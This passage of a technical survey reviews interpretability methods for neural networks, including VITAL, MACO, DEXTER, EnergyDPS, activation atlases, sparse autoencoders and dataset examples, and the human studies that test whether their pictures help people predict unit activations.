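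For 90 inner units, Görgün and colleagues checked whether the units respond to their own pictures. They compared the computed images with the 50 real images that activate each unit most. One of their metrics, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a computed image activates the unit more than one of these real images does. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL's pictures therefore activate the units about as strongly as the best real examples, which is a demanding comparison. This tests faithfulness in the narrow sense of response, and still leaves open which parts of a picture cause the response. (Both the MACO and the VITAL teams also tested their images on people.)

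### Searching through text prompts

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion guides these steps with a text prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the prompt whose images most activate a chosen unit or class.

Their method begins with a sentence containing blanks, which the language model BERT fills in. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier processes the image. The gradient of the activation then flows back through all three networks to a short list of trainable numbers placed in front of BERT's input. Only these numbers change, and they affect which words BERT fills in. The gradient proved too weak after passing through all three networks, so the program also stores the words that have given the best activations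 so far and trains the numbers to make BERT predict them. After the search, another model captions the images and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on.

Carnemolla and colleagues measured realism with CLIP-IQA, an automatic score of image quality. DEXTER scored 0.94, and DiffExplainer, a predecessor that optimises the prompt as numbers without turning it into words, scored 0.89. To measure faithfulness, they generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many activated the intended class. DEXTER averaged 75.4 out of 100, while a prompt containing only the class name averaged 64.7.

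Nearly all of that gain came from the half of the classes where the classifier's main features were incidental to the object, such as a typical background. On these classes, DEXTER scored 63.0 and the class name alone scored 43.1. On the classes where human annotators had marked the main features as parts of the object, the scores were 87.9 and 86.4. The search is therefore most useful where the classifier relies on something other than the named object, though results varied widely between classes.

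Stable Diffusion and BERT have their own biases, so Carnemolla and colleagues checked whether these affected DEXTER's results. They started some searches with misleading words, such as "lion" for the tiger class, and DEXTER still found features of the right class. This rules out dependence on a bad starting point, but not a constant bias, such as always generating tigers in long grass. In a second, more direct check, they added the most prominent cue from each written report to the image prompt, and the classifier's activation rose.

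Searching through words also works poorly for features that have no name. In a study with 100 participants, people tended to use meaning and context to match DEXTER's images to the regions the classifier attended to, and shape, texture and colour to match DiffExplainer's. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a more serious failure on a feature inside DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This is only one feature, tested by a competing team, but it looks like a wing-shaped pattern, which a few words might not specify.

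### The closest distribution with a required activation

The same 2026 paper removes the text prompt and treats the trade-off as a mathematical problem. It replaces the single best image with a probability distribution q over images. Images sampled from q must have an average activation of at least m. Among all distributions that meet this requirement, the paper chooses the one closest to p, the distribution of natural images.

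It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))],

where E_q means the average over samples from q. The divergence is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

If s(x) is the activation for image x, the closest distribution is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours high activations. The distribution is an exponential tilt of p, so raising an image's activation by 1 multiplies its weight by e^β.

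The proof needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. From the formula for q_β, log(q_β(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) − log Z. For any distribution q, it follows that

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β E_q[s(x)] − log Z.

If q meets the requirement, its average activation is at least m, so its cost KL(q‖p) is at least βm − log Z. Now choose β so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m. The term KL(q‖q_β) is zero when q is q_β itself, so q_β costs exactly βm − log Z, and no other distribution can match it. (If natural images already meet the requirement, β is zero and nothing changes.)

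A one-dimensional example shows what the tilt gains over a simple cutoff. Let natural inputs be single numbers from a standard normal distribution, with s(x) = x. Keeping only values above 2 leaves 2.28 per cent of them, with a mean of 2.37. Each surviving value becomes about 44 times as probable as before, so the KL cost is log 44, or 3.78 nats. For the tilt,

exp(−x²/2) exp(βx) = exp(β²/2) exp(−(x − β)²/2),

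which is the same bell curve moved to a centre of β, with Z = exp(β²/2). Setting β to 2.37 gives the same mean as the cutoff. The cost is β² − β²/2 = β²/2, or 2.82 nats.

The cutoff departs further from the natural distribution because it excludes every value below 2. About 35 per cent of the tilted distribution lies below 2, balanced by more values far above it. The cutoff also places 73 per cent of its samples between 2 and 2.5. Moving the border from 2 to 2.1 discards 21 per cent of the sample, whereas a tilt adjusted to the same new mean shifts only 3.5 per cent of its probability. Selecting real images above an activation threshold has the same weakness.

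The theorem doesn't solve the lawn mower problem. The tilt preserves the natural relative frequency of images that activate the unit equally. If 90 per cent of lawn mower photographs contain grass, and the unit responds equally with and without it, then 90 per cent of the lawn mower images drawn from the tilted distribution also contain grass. Looking at many samples helps, because anything that varies between them is probably unnecessary to the unit's response, but it can't separate the effects of two things that almost always occur together in photographs. The tilt is optimal when interpretability is defined as closeness to natural images, and that definition is open to dispute.

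### Why the most probable image can be untypical

Activation maximisation with a penalty looks for the image x that maximises a(x) − R(x), the activation minus the penalty. This is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − R(x)). In high dimensions, the most probable image can be unlike almost every sample from the distribution.

Suppose each pixel in a 100 by 100 pixel image varies independently around mid-grey, following a normal distribution. The most probable image is uniformly grey, because mid-grey is the most probable value for every pixel. Yet practically every sample looks like television static. Each particular image of static is less probable than the grey one, but there are so many more of them that they account for nearly all the probability.

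If one pixel's standard deviation is the unit of length, a typical sample of 10,000 independent pixels lies at a distance of about √10,000 = 100 from uniform grey. The chance of a sample lying within a distance of 50 is below exp(−1,406), or less than one in 10⁶¹⁰, by the bound in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Pixels in photographs are not independent, so this number does not apply to them. An optimised image can still be far from typical photographs, because it can push every favoured property to its extreme at once, as no ordinary input would.

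### Sampling with a diffusion model

The paper's practical method, EnergyDPS, samples approximately from the tilted distribution, using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet in place of p. Sampling starts from pure noise. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the clean image behind the current noisy one. The program passes this prediction to the network under study and computes the gradient of the activation. It then takes the usual denoising step and adds a small move along the gradient, proportional to β. The program omits this move when the activation exceeds a set cap.

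Exact sampling would need a different correction at every noise level, and nobody can calculate them directly. Using the predicted clean image is an approximation, so the paper's proof of exactness applies only to an ideal version of the sampler.

The main test used 100 features that a sparse autoencoder variant had found in DINOv3. The researchers tuned MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS to reach similar average activations (16.5, 15.3 and 16.2), then compared the images on two automatic measures of image quality. On QualiCLIP, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On NRQM, EnergyDPS scored 6.78, DiffExplainer 6.75 and MACO 4.49. Both metrics measure realism. The test controlled for faithfulness only by matching activations, which makes the comparison fairer but does not show which image better represents the feature. EnergyDPS's advantage also depends on the layer, and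 at a later one it tied with MACO on QualiCLIP at 0.43.

Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a common concept, without knowing which method had made them. The human ratings averaged about 2.9 for EnergyDPS and about 2 for each of the other methods. The raters disagreed a good deal. One gave MACO an average of 1.02 and another gave it 2.77. These ratings measure legibility, and the common concept that makes a set legible can come partly from the prior.

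The researchers also replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on photographs of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but NRQM hardly changed, from 6.78 to 6.74, and both scores remained above MACO's. A faces-only prior is unsuitable for explaining 100 random features of a general image model, yet it still scored well. This suggests that these metrics would not detect a prior that was adding the wrong content.

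In another experiment, the program steered images towards both a high activation of one feature and a text description of a great white shark. As the researchers increased the text's influence, the images changed markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different images can therefore activate the same feature to a similar degree, and the prior influences which of them a viewer sees.

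EnergyDPS can also show how a feature's images change with the required activation. For one feature, moderate activations gave green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, often without a ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared consistently and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the images for the highest activations would probably call the feature a tennis ball detector and miss its response to the court.

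## Real examples, multiple meanings and directions across units

The simplest way to keep a picture natural is to use a real photograph. A researcher runs a collection of photographs through the network and looks at the few that activate one unit most. If the unit receives only part of the image, the program can crop each photograph to that part. With text, the top examples are sentences or single words. This method needs no gradient or natural-image prior, and it can show inputs that activate the unit only moderately. In some experiments, people predicted a unit's responses better from real images than from computed ones.

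The first weakness of real examples is that they cannot separate things that occur together, such as lawn mowers and grass. If the top nine photographs all show dogs' faces, the unit may respond only to the eyes or the fur. Computed images can help, because gradient ascent is unlikely to add a face around a pair of eyes if the eyes alone activate the unit. *Feature Visualization* gives this as a main reason for computing images. Covering the eyes in the photographs and measuring the activation again would be a more direct test.

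Top examples also leave out near misses. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a language-model feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" covers every such case, and it scored well on an automated test that mainly measures coverage. Sentences with "stop" in other phrases would show that the description is too broad, but the feature is inactive on them, so they never appear in a list of top examples.

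### The same unit in different collections

The second weakness is that the answer depends on the collection searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using a Google language model from 2018. The version of BERT they used represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of one unit. They searched 624,712 sentences from questions on the website Quora, two samples of Wikipedia, and novels. Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia sample, the top sentences reported events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who had searched only one collection could have described the unit confidently and missed the other patterns.

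In a wider test, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples for units (80 per cent), 27 of 33 for random directions (82 per cent), and 4 of 29 random selections (14 per cent). Across the four collections, a unit showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

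*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that in this setting a convincing description does not distinguish a unit from a random direction. But the samples were small, so a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points could have been missed. The result therefore doesn't clearly conflict with the finding that random directions in GoogLeNet are interpretable somewhat less often than single units.

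Random directions can produce patterns because BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together. If e and e′ are the representations of two sentences, and v is a direction of length 1, their activations along v differ by

|v · e − v · e′| ≤ ‖e − e′‖.

Sentences that are close together in the space have nearly equal activations in every direction. The neighbours of the top-ranked sentence are therefore likely to rank just below it, and the top ten share a theme. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so each has a different cluster at the far end of the same direction. Outliers contribute to the illusion too. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences farthest from the rest supplied 48 per cent of the top examples, but the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers.

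Some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a common word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs within a single collection of sentences, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four collections. By chance, the rate would be 1.7 per cent in one collection and practically zero in all four.

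Image networks have a similar problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of a scene classifier with an automatic method that finds the annotated concept best matching a unit's strong activations. They did this once with the ADE20k photograph collection and once with Pascal, and about half the units got very different labels. Unit 239 was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. A unit could respond to both concepts, but the concept found with one collection usually scored below the method's threshold in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the collections' contents differ. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images.

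Some features have no top examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 15 per cent of the 131,000 features in a dictionary built for the language model Gemma 2 9B never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Other text might activate them.

Later tests on sparse autoencoder features are more encouraging. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the representations that a search system uses for medical texts. A language model described each feature from its top examples in one medical collection, then used only the description to predict whether the feature would be active on new texts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcomes in the original collection and 0.23 to 0.33 in five others, so the meanings partly carried over. When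 the model received the raw examples instead of a description, the correlation was 0.31 in the original collection and 0.14 to 0.22 in the others. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that a feature related to false statements by a language model kept its meaning in a second collection, though this result covers only one feature.

### Several pictures for one unit

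A ranked list can at least show several kinds of input side by side. Activation maximisation normally gives one image, which is a serious problem for a polysemantic unit. A unit might, for example, add the output of a cat-face detector to that of a car detector. If the image has room for both, gradient ascent produces a mixture of the two that hardly any photograph contains. If both would have to occupy the same pixels, the search may produce only the cat, and the image won't show that the unit also responds to cars.

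Even a unit with one meaning may respond to inputs that look very different. A bell pepper unit has to respond to red and green peppers, whole or cut open. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* computes a separate image for each appearance, or facet, of a class:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record their representations in a late layer, with 4,096 numbers each.
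2. Reduce these to 50 numbers, then to two with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points together but can distort the distances between groups.
3. Divide the resulting map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and use the blurry result in place of noise as the starting image for gradient ascent.

For the "grocery store" class, the images show rows of produce, a cashier and the front of a shop. The network labels some of the produce images "fig" or "custard apple" first and "grocery store" second. For a unit inside the network, the method starts from the 1,000 validation images, or image patches, that activate it most. The facets hardly differ in the first two layers. From the third layer they begin to differ in pose and colour, and in later layers they show very different objects.

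The researcher fixes the number of clusters in advance, so a setting of ten produces ten images whether the unit has two facets or twenty. The averaged photographs may also leave traces in these images that have little to do with the unit.

*Feature Visualization* uses no photographs, but optimises several images together and rewards them for differing. For each image, the program builds a table G, known as a Gram matrix. The entry for channels i and j is the product of their activations, summed over all positions p:

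Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p).

The table records which channels are active together, but not where in the image. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the tables for each pair of images. The search maximises this term along with the unit's activation.

A layer with two channels and two positions illustrates which differences the search rewards. If both channels have activations (1, 0), all four entries of G are 1. Moving the whole pattern to the second position gives (0, 1) for both channels but leaves G unchanged, so the similarity is 1 and the move is not rewarded. If the channels are active at different positions, with (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diagonal entries of G are 1 and the others are 0. The similarity to the first G is then 2/(2 × √2), or about 0.71, and the search rewards this lower value.

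One GoogLeNet unit shows why this is useful. Its ordinary computed image contains two eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has upward curves, so fur texture is a better description. The dataset examples broadly fit this description, and include a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. The ordinary computed image had mixed up properties that occur together, which computing images is supposed to avoid. The diversity term can mislead too, by adding unrelated details, including eyes, or by blending types of ball that a person would want to see separately.

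Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split the unit itself by looking at how the previous layer produces each strong activation. Suppose a unit has weights (2, 2, 1). A dog photograph produces activations (3, 0, 1) in the previous layer, and a violin photograph produces (0, 3, 1). Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of (6, 0, 1) for the dog and (0, 6, 1) for the violin. Both add up to 7, so the unit's output is the same, but the contributions are clearly different.

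DUNE collects the contributions to a unit's top activations, scales them to equal length and clusters them with an algorithm that also determines the number of clusters. It creates a subunit for each cluster. In the example, the dog subunit gets weights (2, 0, ½) and the violin subunit gets (0, 2, ½), because the third input contributes equally to both. For the dog photograph, the subunits output 6.5 and 0.5, which again add up to 7. The subunits' weights always add up to the original weights, so replacing the unit with its subunits doesn't change the network's behaviour.

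Any division of the weights, even a random one, would have this property, so it doesn't show that the subunits are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues tested whether they are on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, by measuring how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over a whole image collection. The original units scored 10.5 and DUNE's subunits 34.1. The best sparse autoencoder scored 33.0, but using its reconstructions in place of the original activations lowered classification accuracy from 84.3 to 81.3 per cent. DUNE depends on the dataset, since a meaning that is missing from the top activations gets no subunit. It also splits every unit separately, so subunits of different units may represent the same concept.

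### Showing a direction

A sparse autoencoder works on the whole layer at once and computes one number for each of its directions. Researchers use this number like a unit's activation, ranking real inputs by it or maximising it by gradient ascent. A common design keeps only the k largest numbers for each input and sets the rest to zero. Gradient ascent then has to use the value before this cut-off, because a number outside the top k has a gradient of zero.

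The directions seem easier to interpret than units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared 100 randomly chosen features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, with 100 randomly chosen units. Another model wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for the features. When inspected by hand, units typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

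*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found the same in vision transformers, image networks that cut an image into patches and keep a separate list of activations for each. People rated pictures of features and units without knowing which they were seeing, and they rated the features higher in every layer.

The study also found that the usual method of showing the whole images that most activate a feature often isn't enough to interpret it. A typical transformer divides an image into 14 by 14 patches, so a feature that is active on one patch may concern only about half a per cent of the picture. For example, one first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners that fit within a single patch. Its top images could show a window, a book and a street sign, with nothing obvious in common. Adding the most active patch and the image's class made features much easier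 to interpret, and showed that early-layer features that had looked meaningless were consistent.

Cropping a patch can also hide why a feature responds to it. Some early features respond to a particular row or column of the image, whatever it contains. The patches that activate them share only their position, which a viewer cannot see in the crops.

### Activation atlases

Units in a network act together, so looking at features one at a time doesn't show which combinations are common. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped these combinations for GoogLeNet. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activations of all channels in a layer at one random position per photograph, which gave a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers. UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, arranged the lists in two dimensions,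 placing similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the original lists within each cell, and computed an image for every average.

The last step is feature inversion, the search for an image that reproduces a given list of activations. The simplest version minimises the squared distance between the image's activations h and the target v. Carter and colleagues instead maximised

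(h · v) × cosⁿ(h, v),

where the cosine measures how closely h and v point the same way. For the target (1, 0), activations of (3, 4) have a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, while (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 1. With n = 0 the search prefers (3, 4), although most of its activation is in the wrong channel. With n = 2 the scores are 1.08 and 2, and it prefers (2, 0).

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. Carter and colleagues also labelled each cell with the class it most supports. One cell that supports "great white shark" looks like a shark's mouth, but it supports "baseball" even more, apparently because red stitching resembles teeth and gums. To test whether a baseball could therefore push the network towards "great white shark", they pasted a small one onto a photograph of a grey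 whale, and the network's answer changed to the shark. They tried ten such additions, each on 1,000 photographs, and changed the answer to the intended class about two times in five. This is good evidence that the atlas can reveal how the network behaves, although they chose the additions by hand and not every pair of classes suggested one.

Averaging can create combinations that no input produces. The average of (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (2, 2), which would look like a joint response to two things that never occurred together. A coarse grid makes this more likely and can hide rare features. The layout also depends on the mapping method's settings, and the same feature can appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers. Like top examples, an atlas shows only what the sampled photographs contain.

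Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, tested whether experts can read atlases of microscope images. They used UNI, a vision transformer for pathology, and trained a final layer to recognise nine types of colorectal tissue or up to eleven cancers. They built the atlases from layer 14 of 24, because earlier layers mostly represented simple patterns and later ones gave fragmented maps. They arranged the activations on a grid with t-SNE and averaged them within each cell. For each cell, they then generated an image by minimising the squared distance between its activations and that average.

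Four pathologists independently named the tissue or cancer in each computed image. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for the nine tissues. If all nine were equally common, this would mean that two pathologists agreed on about 63 per cent of the images. For a set of five cancers, kappa was 0.82 when colon and rectal cancer counted as one group and 0.59 when they were separate. For the full set of eleven cancers, it was 0.37 for broad groups and 0.11 for individual cancers.

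Gustav and colleagues attribute the overlap in the atlases to real similarity between the cancers, since experts also agreed less on real images of the harder classes. That is probably part of the explanation, but their results suggest that computing the images also loses information. For the nine tissues, kappa was 0.75 on real images and 0.31 on images that maximised a class score. Agreement also doesn't show that the pathologists understood the network, because four people can agree on what an image looks like and still be wrong about what the network uses.

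## Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

Prediction is a more demanding test than agreement between viewers. If a picture explains a unit, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. The experimenter can check the prediction by running that image through the network, without anyone deciding beforehand what the unit means.

The score needs a baseline, because people may answer correctly by luck or common sense. Ideally, one group sees no pictures and another sees real photographs that activate the unit. Computed pictures are worth making only if they help people more than either alternative.

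### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network, using channels of GoogLeNet and images computed with the 2017 Fourier method. In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought activated a channel more strongly. Nine reference images that strongly activated the channel appeared on one side of the screen, and nine that activated it least appeared on the other. The reference images were either all computed or all real. In a ranking of 50,000 photographs by activation, one of the two new photographs was among the 20 lowest and the other was about 100th from the top.

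Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. Participants who saw no reference images scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Computed images raised accuracy to 82 per cent, and photographs raised it to 92 per cent. Participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with computed images, and were more often certain of them.

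A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images. With nine images at each extreme of activation, participants scored 91 per cent using photographs and 72 per cent using computed images. With only one strongly activating image, they scored 73 and 64 per cent. The ten experts did no better than the thirteen lay participants. In the first experiment, channels chosen for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones, although it included only nine channels chosen this way.

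Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs. This is reasonable, but participants can also succeed by matching the general look of the images, so the task hardly tests whether computed images help people separate things that occur together, such as mowers and grass.

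### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph affects a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain square 90 pixels wide covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants chose the copy that activated the channel more, which requires some idea of which part of the photograph matters to the channel.

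Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, each saw a different kind of reference image, and each person judged 18 pairs.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine computed images | 67–68% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four computed images, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the other groups. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the recruited participants.

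The 60 per cent baseline is above chance because viewers can guess that a unit responds to the main object. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gives 63 per cent, as does always choosing the copy whose square hides the area with less contrast. The computed images improve on these rules by only 4 or 5 points, which is weak support for the claim that they show what causes a unit to respond. The mixed display did no better, although researchers often look at both kinds of image together in the hope that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

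The averages hide large differences between channels. Participants did very well on a few, were near chance on many, and fell clearly below chance on one. The task also limited how well anyone could score. A fixed square may cover only part of what the unit responds to, and in some photographs covering either position had a similar effect on the activation. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two effects differed more. The pictures gave little help in predicting the effect of this intervention on these 18 channels, but finer changes to an image might give a different result.

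### Tests of MACO and VITAL

These experiments used the 2017 Fourier method, so newer methods might do better. Fel and colleagues adapted the covering task to test MACO, a newer method that fixes the strength of every wave in the image. They analysed answers from 174 people, who saw Fourier images, one of two versions of MACO images, or no pictures. One MACO version used transparency to hide areas that had mattered little during the search. Each participant judged 57 pairs, drawn from 19 classes in each of three networks.

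In a pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no pictures were still right 83 per cent of the time, because one of the two squares often covered only background. So in the main study, Fel and colleagues moved this square to another object or to another part of the same object.

The results are given as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Compared with no pictures, MACO doubled the odds with transparency and multiplied them by about 2.5 without it. If people without pictures were right 60 per cent of the time, these factors would raise their accuracy to about 75 and 79 per cent. Both versions did significantly better than the Fourier method, which did not differ significantly from no pictures. The vision transformer was the hardest model to predict.

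This is better evidence for MACO than the realism metrics, because it measures what people can do with the images. But all the units were in the output layer and stood for classes such as broccoli, peacock and cowboy boot. A viewer who recognises broccoli in the picture can choose the copy in which the broccoli is visible, without learning anything about the network's inner units. The study also had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

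Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which makes pictures whose activations match those of real images, with 58 participants in three tasks. Participants rated how well a picture suited a class name, rated how well a picture of an inner unit matched real image patches that activate it, and described class pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three. A language model scored how similar each description was to the hidden class name, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 above the medians for MACO and DeepInversion.

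Participants make no predictions about the network in any of these tasks. In the first, they are given a name, so they know what to look for. The second measures how closely the picture resembles highly activating patches, which VITAL uses as references when it computes the picture. The free descriptions avoid both problems, but they show only that people can recognise the class. A picture could score just as well if it added typical details that the network ignores.

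A separate study with 42 participants did use a two-image choice. It covered four class units and nine inner units of ResNet-50.

| Method | Class units | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

If each participant answered once per method for the class units, VITAL and MACO differ on them by three answers out of 42. The scores are so close to the maximum that the task can hardly separate good methods. These results favour VITAL, but they don't show how much any of the pictures helped, because there was no group without pictures. The pilot for MACO shows how high such a group can score.

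### Whether larger networks are easier to understand

There are two reasons to expect networks to become easier to interpret as they grow. A network with more units has less need to make one unit respond to several unrelated things. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use more of the same features.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea by repeating the two-photograph task on nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network and collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people. About 30 people judged each unit.

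In one study, people predicted units no better when the networks were larger or trained on more data. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet. With computed images as references, scores tended to fall as the networks became better classifiers.

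Photographs helped more than computed images for every network on which the team tested both. The team made no computed images for the transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so. Computed images were significantly more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, though photographs still worked much better. The improvement fits the idea that the noise in computed images comes from the same weakness as adversarial examples.

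A score of 80 per cent does not show that people understand most units fairly well, because the standard task uses photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activation. Telling these apart is much easier than predicting the unit's response to an ordinary photograph. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme pairs, accuracy fell sharply.

### Getting the answer by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another weakness in the two-photograph task. Viewers can answer correctly by learning what a unit does not respond to, without knowing what it does respond to. For example, if the nine images that activate a unit least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the viewer can infer that the other is the answer. Some participants in the original experiment said that the least activating images were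 important to their decisions.

To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the nine most activating images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, about 25,000th out of 50,000, and kept the least activating images. The middle-ranked images carry little or no information about what excites the unit. If the task measured only understanding of what the unit responds to, accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50 per cent. It was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials with 62 people) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (1,840 trials with 46 people). Both results are significantly above chance.

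The two models' baselines also differ enough to reverse their ranking. The 2023 study scored ResNet-50 at 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 at 80 per cent, but ResNet-50 gained 23 percentage points over its baseline, while ViT-B/32 gained 26 or 27.

The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline, which is not the only possible correction. Suppose viewers understand the unit in a share u of the trials and otherwise succeed at the baseline rate b. Their score is then u + (1 − u)b, which gives

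u = (score − b)/(1 − b).

For ResNet-50, u is 0.23/0.40, or 57.5 per cent, and for ViT-B/32 it is 0.264/0.464, or 56.9 per cent. By this calculation the two networks are practically equal. The control therefore shows that raw scores aren't enough to rank networks, but it doesn't firmly establish that the transformer is easier to interpret.

This problem also does not undermine the main finding of Borowski and colleagues. Photographs helped participants more than computed images did, even when participants saw only one strongly activating image and so had no least activating images to use for elimination. The problem is more serious for comparisons between networks and for attempts to replace participants with software. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score for single units that requires no human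 answers. Such a score makes it practical to examine far more units, but if researchers validate it against forced choices, it may reproduce the same shortcut.

### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. In one, participants click where they think a feature is active in a new photograph. In the other, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The features are directions that sparse autoencoders found in each network's final representation, which should reduce the problem of units with several meanings.

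For each feature, participants saw one MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap of where it is active in each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. The correct answers for the clicking task also came from RISE.

A click's score depends on p, the share of pixels in the heatmap with lower values than the clicked one. Let m be the same share for a pixel of average value. The score is

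0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a pixel of average value therefore scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. If anything, the scale gives lower scores for features concentrated in a small area. For such a feature, m might be 0.8, and a click with p = 0.9 would score 0.75. For a more spread-out feature with m = 0.5, the same p would score 0.9. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but clicks at random positions would average only 0.35 on the concentrated feature, compared with 0.5 on the spread-out one.

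The descriptions receive two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and crops from the nine photographs, measured with the image-text model CLIP. Unrelated descriptions and crops score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model.

The study compared six vision transformers. Two learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on large datasets for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. Quality checks left about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The table shows click scores multiplied by 100, and its second column uses heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

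| Network | Clicks (RISE) | Clicks (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
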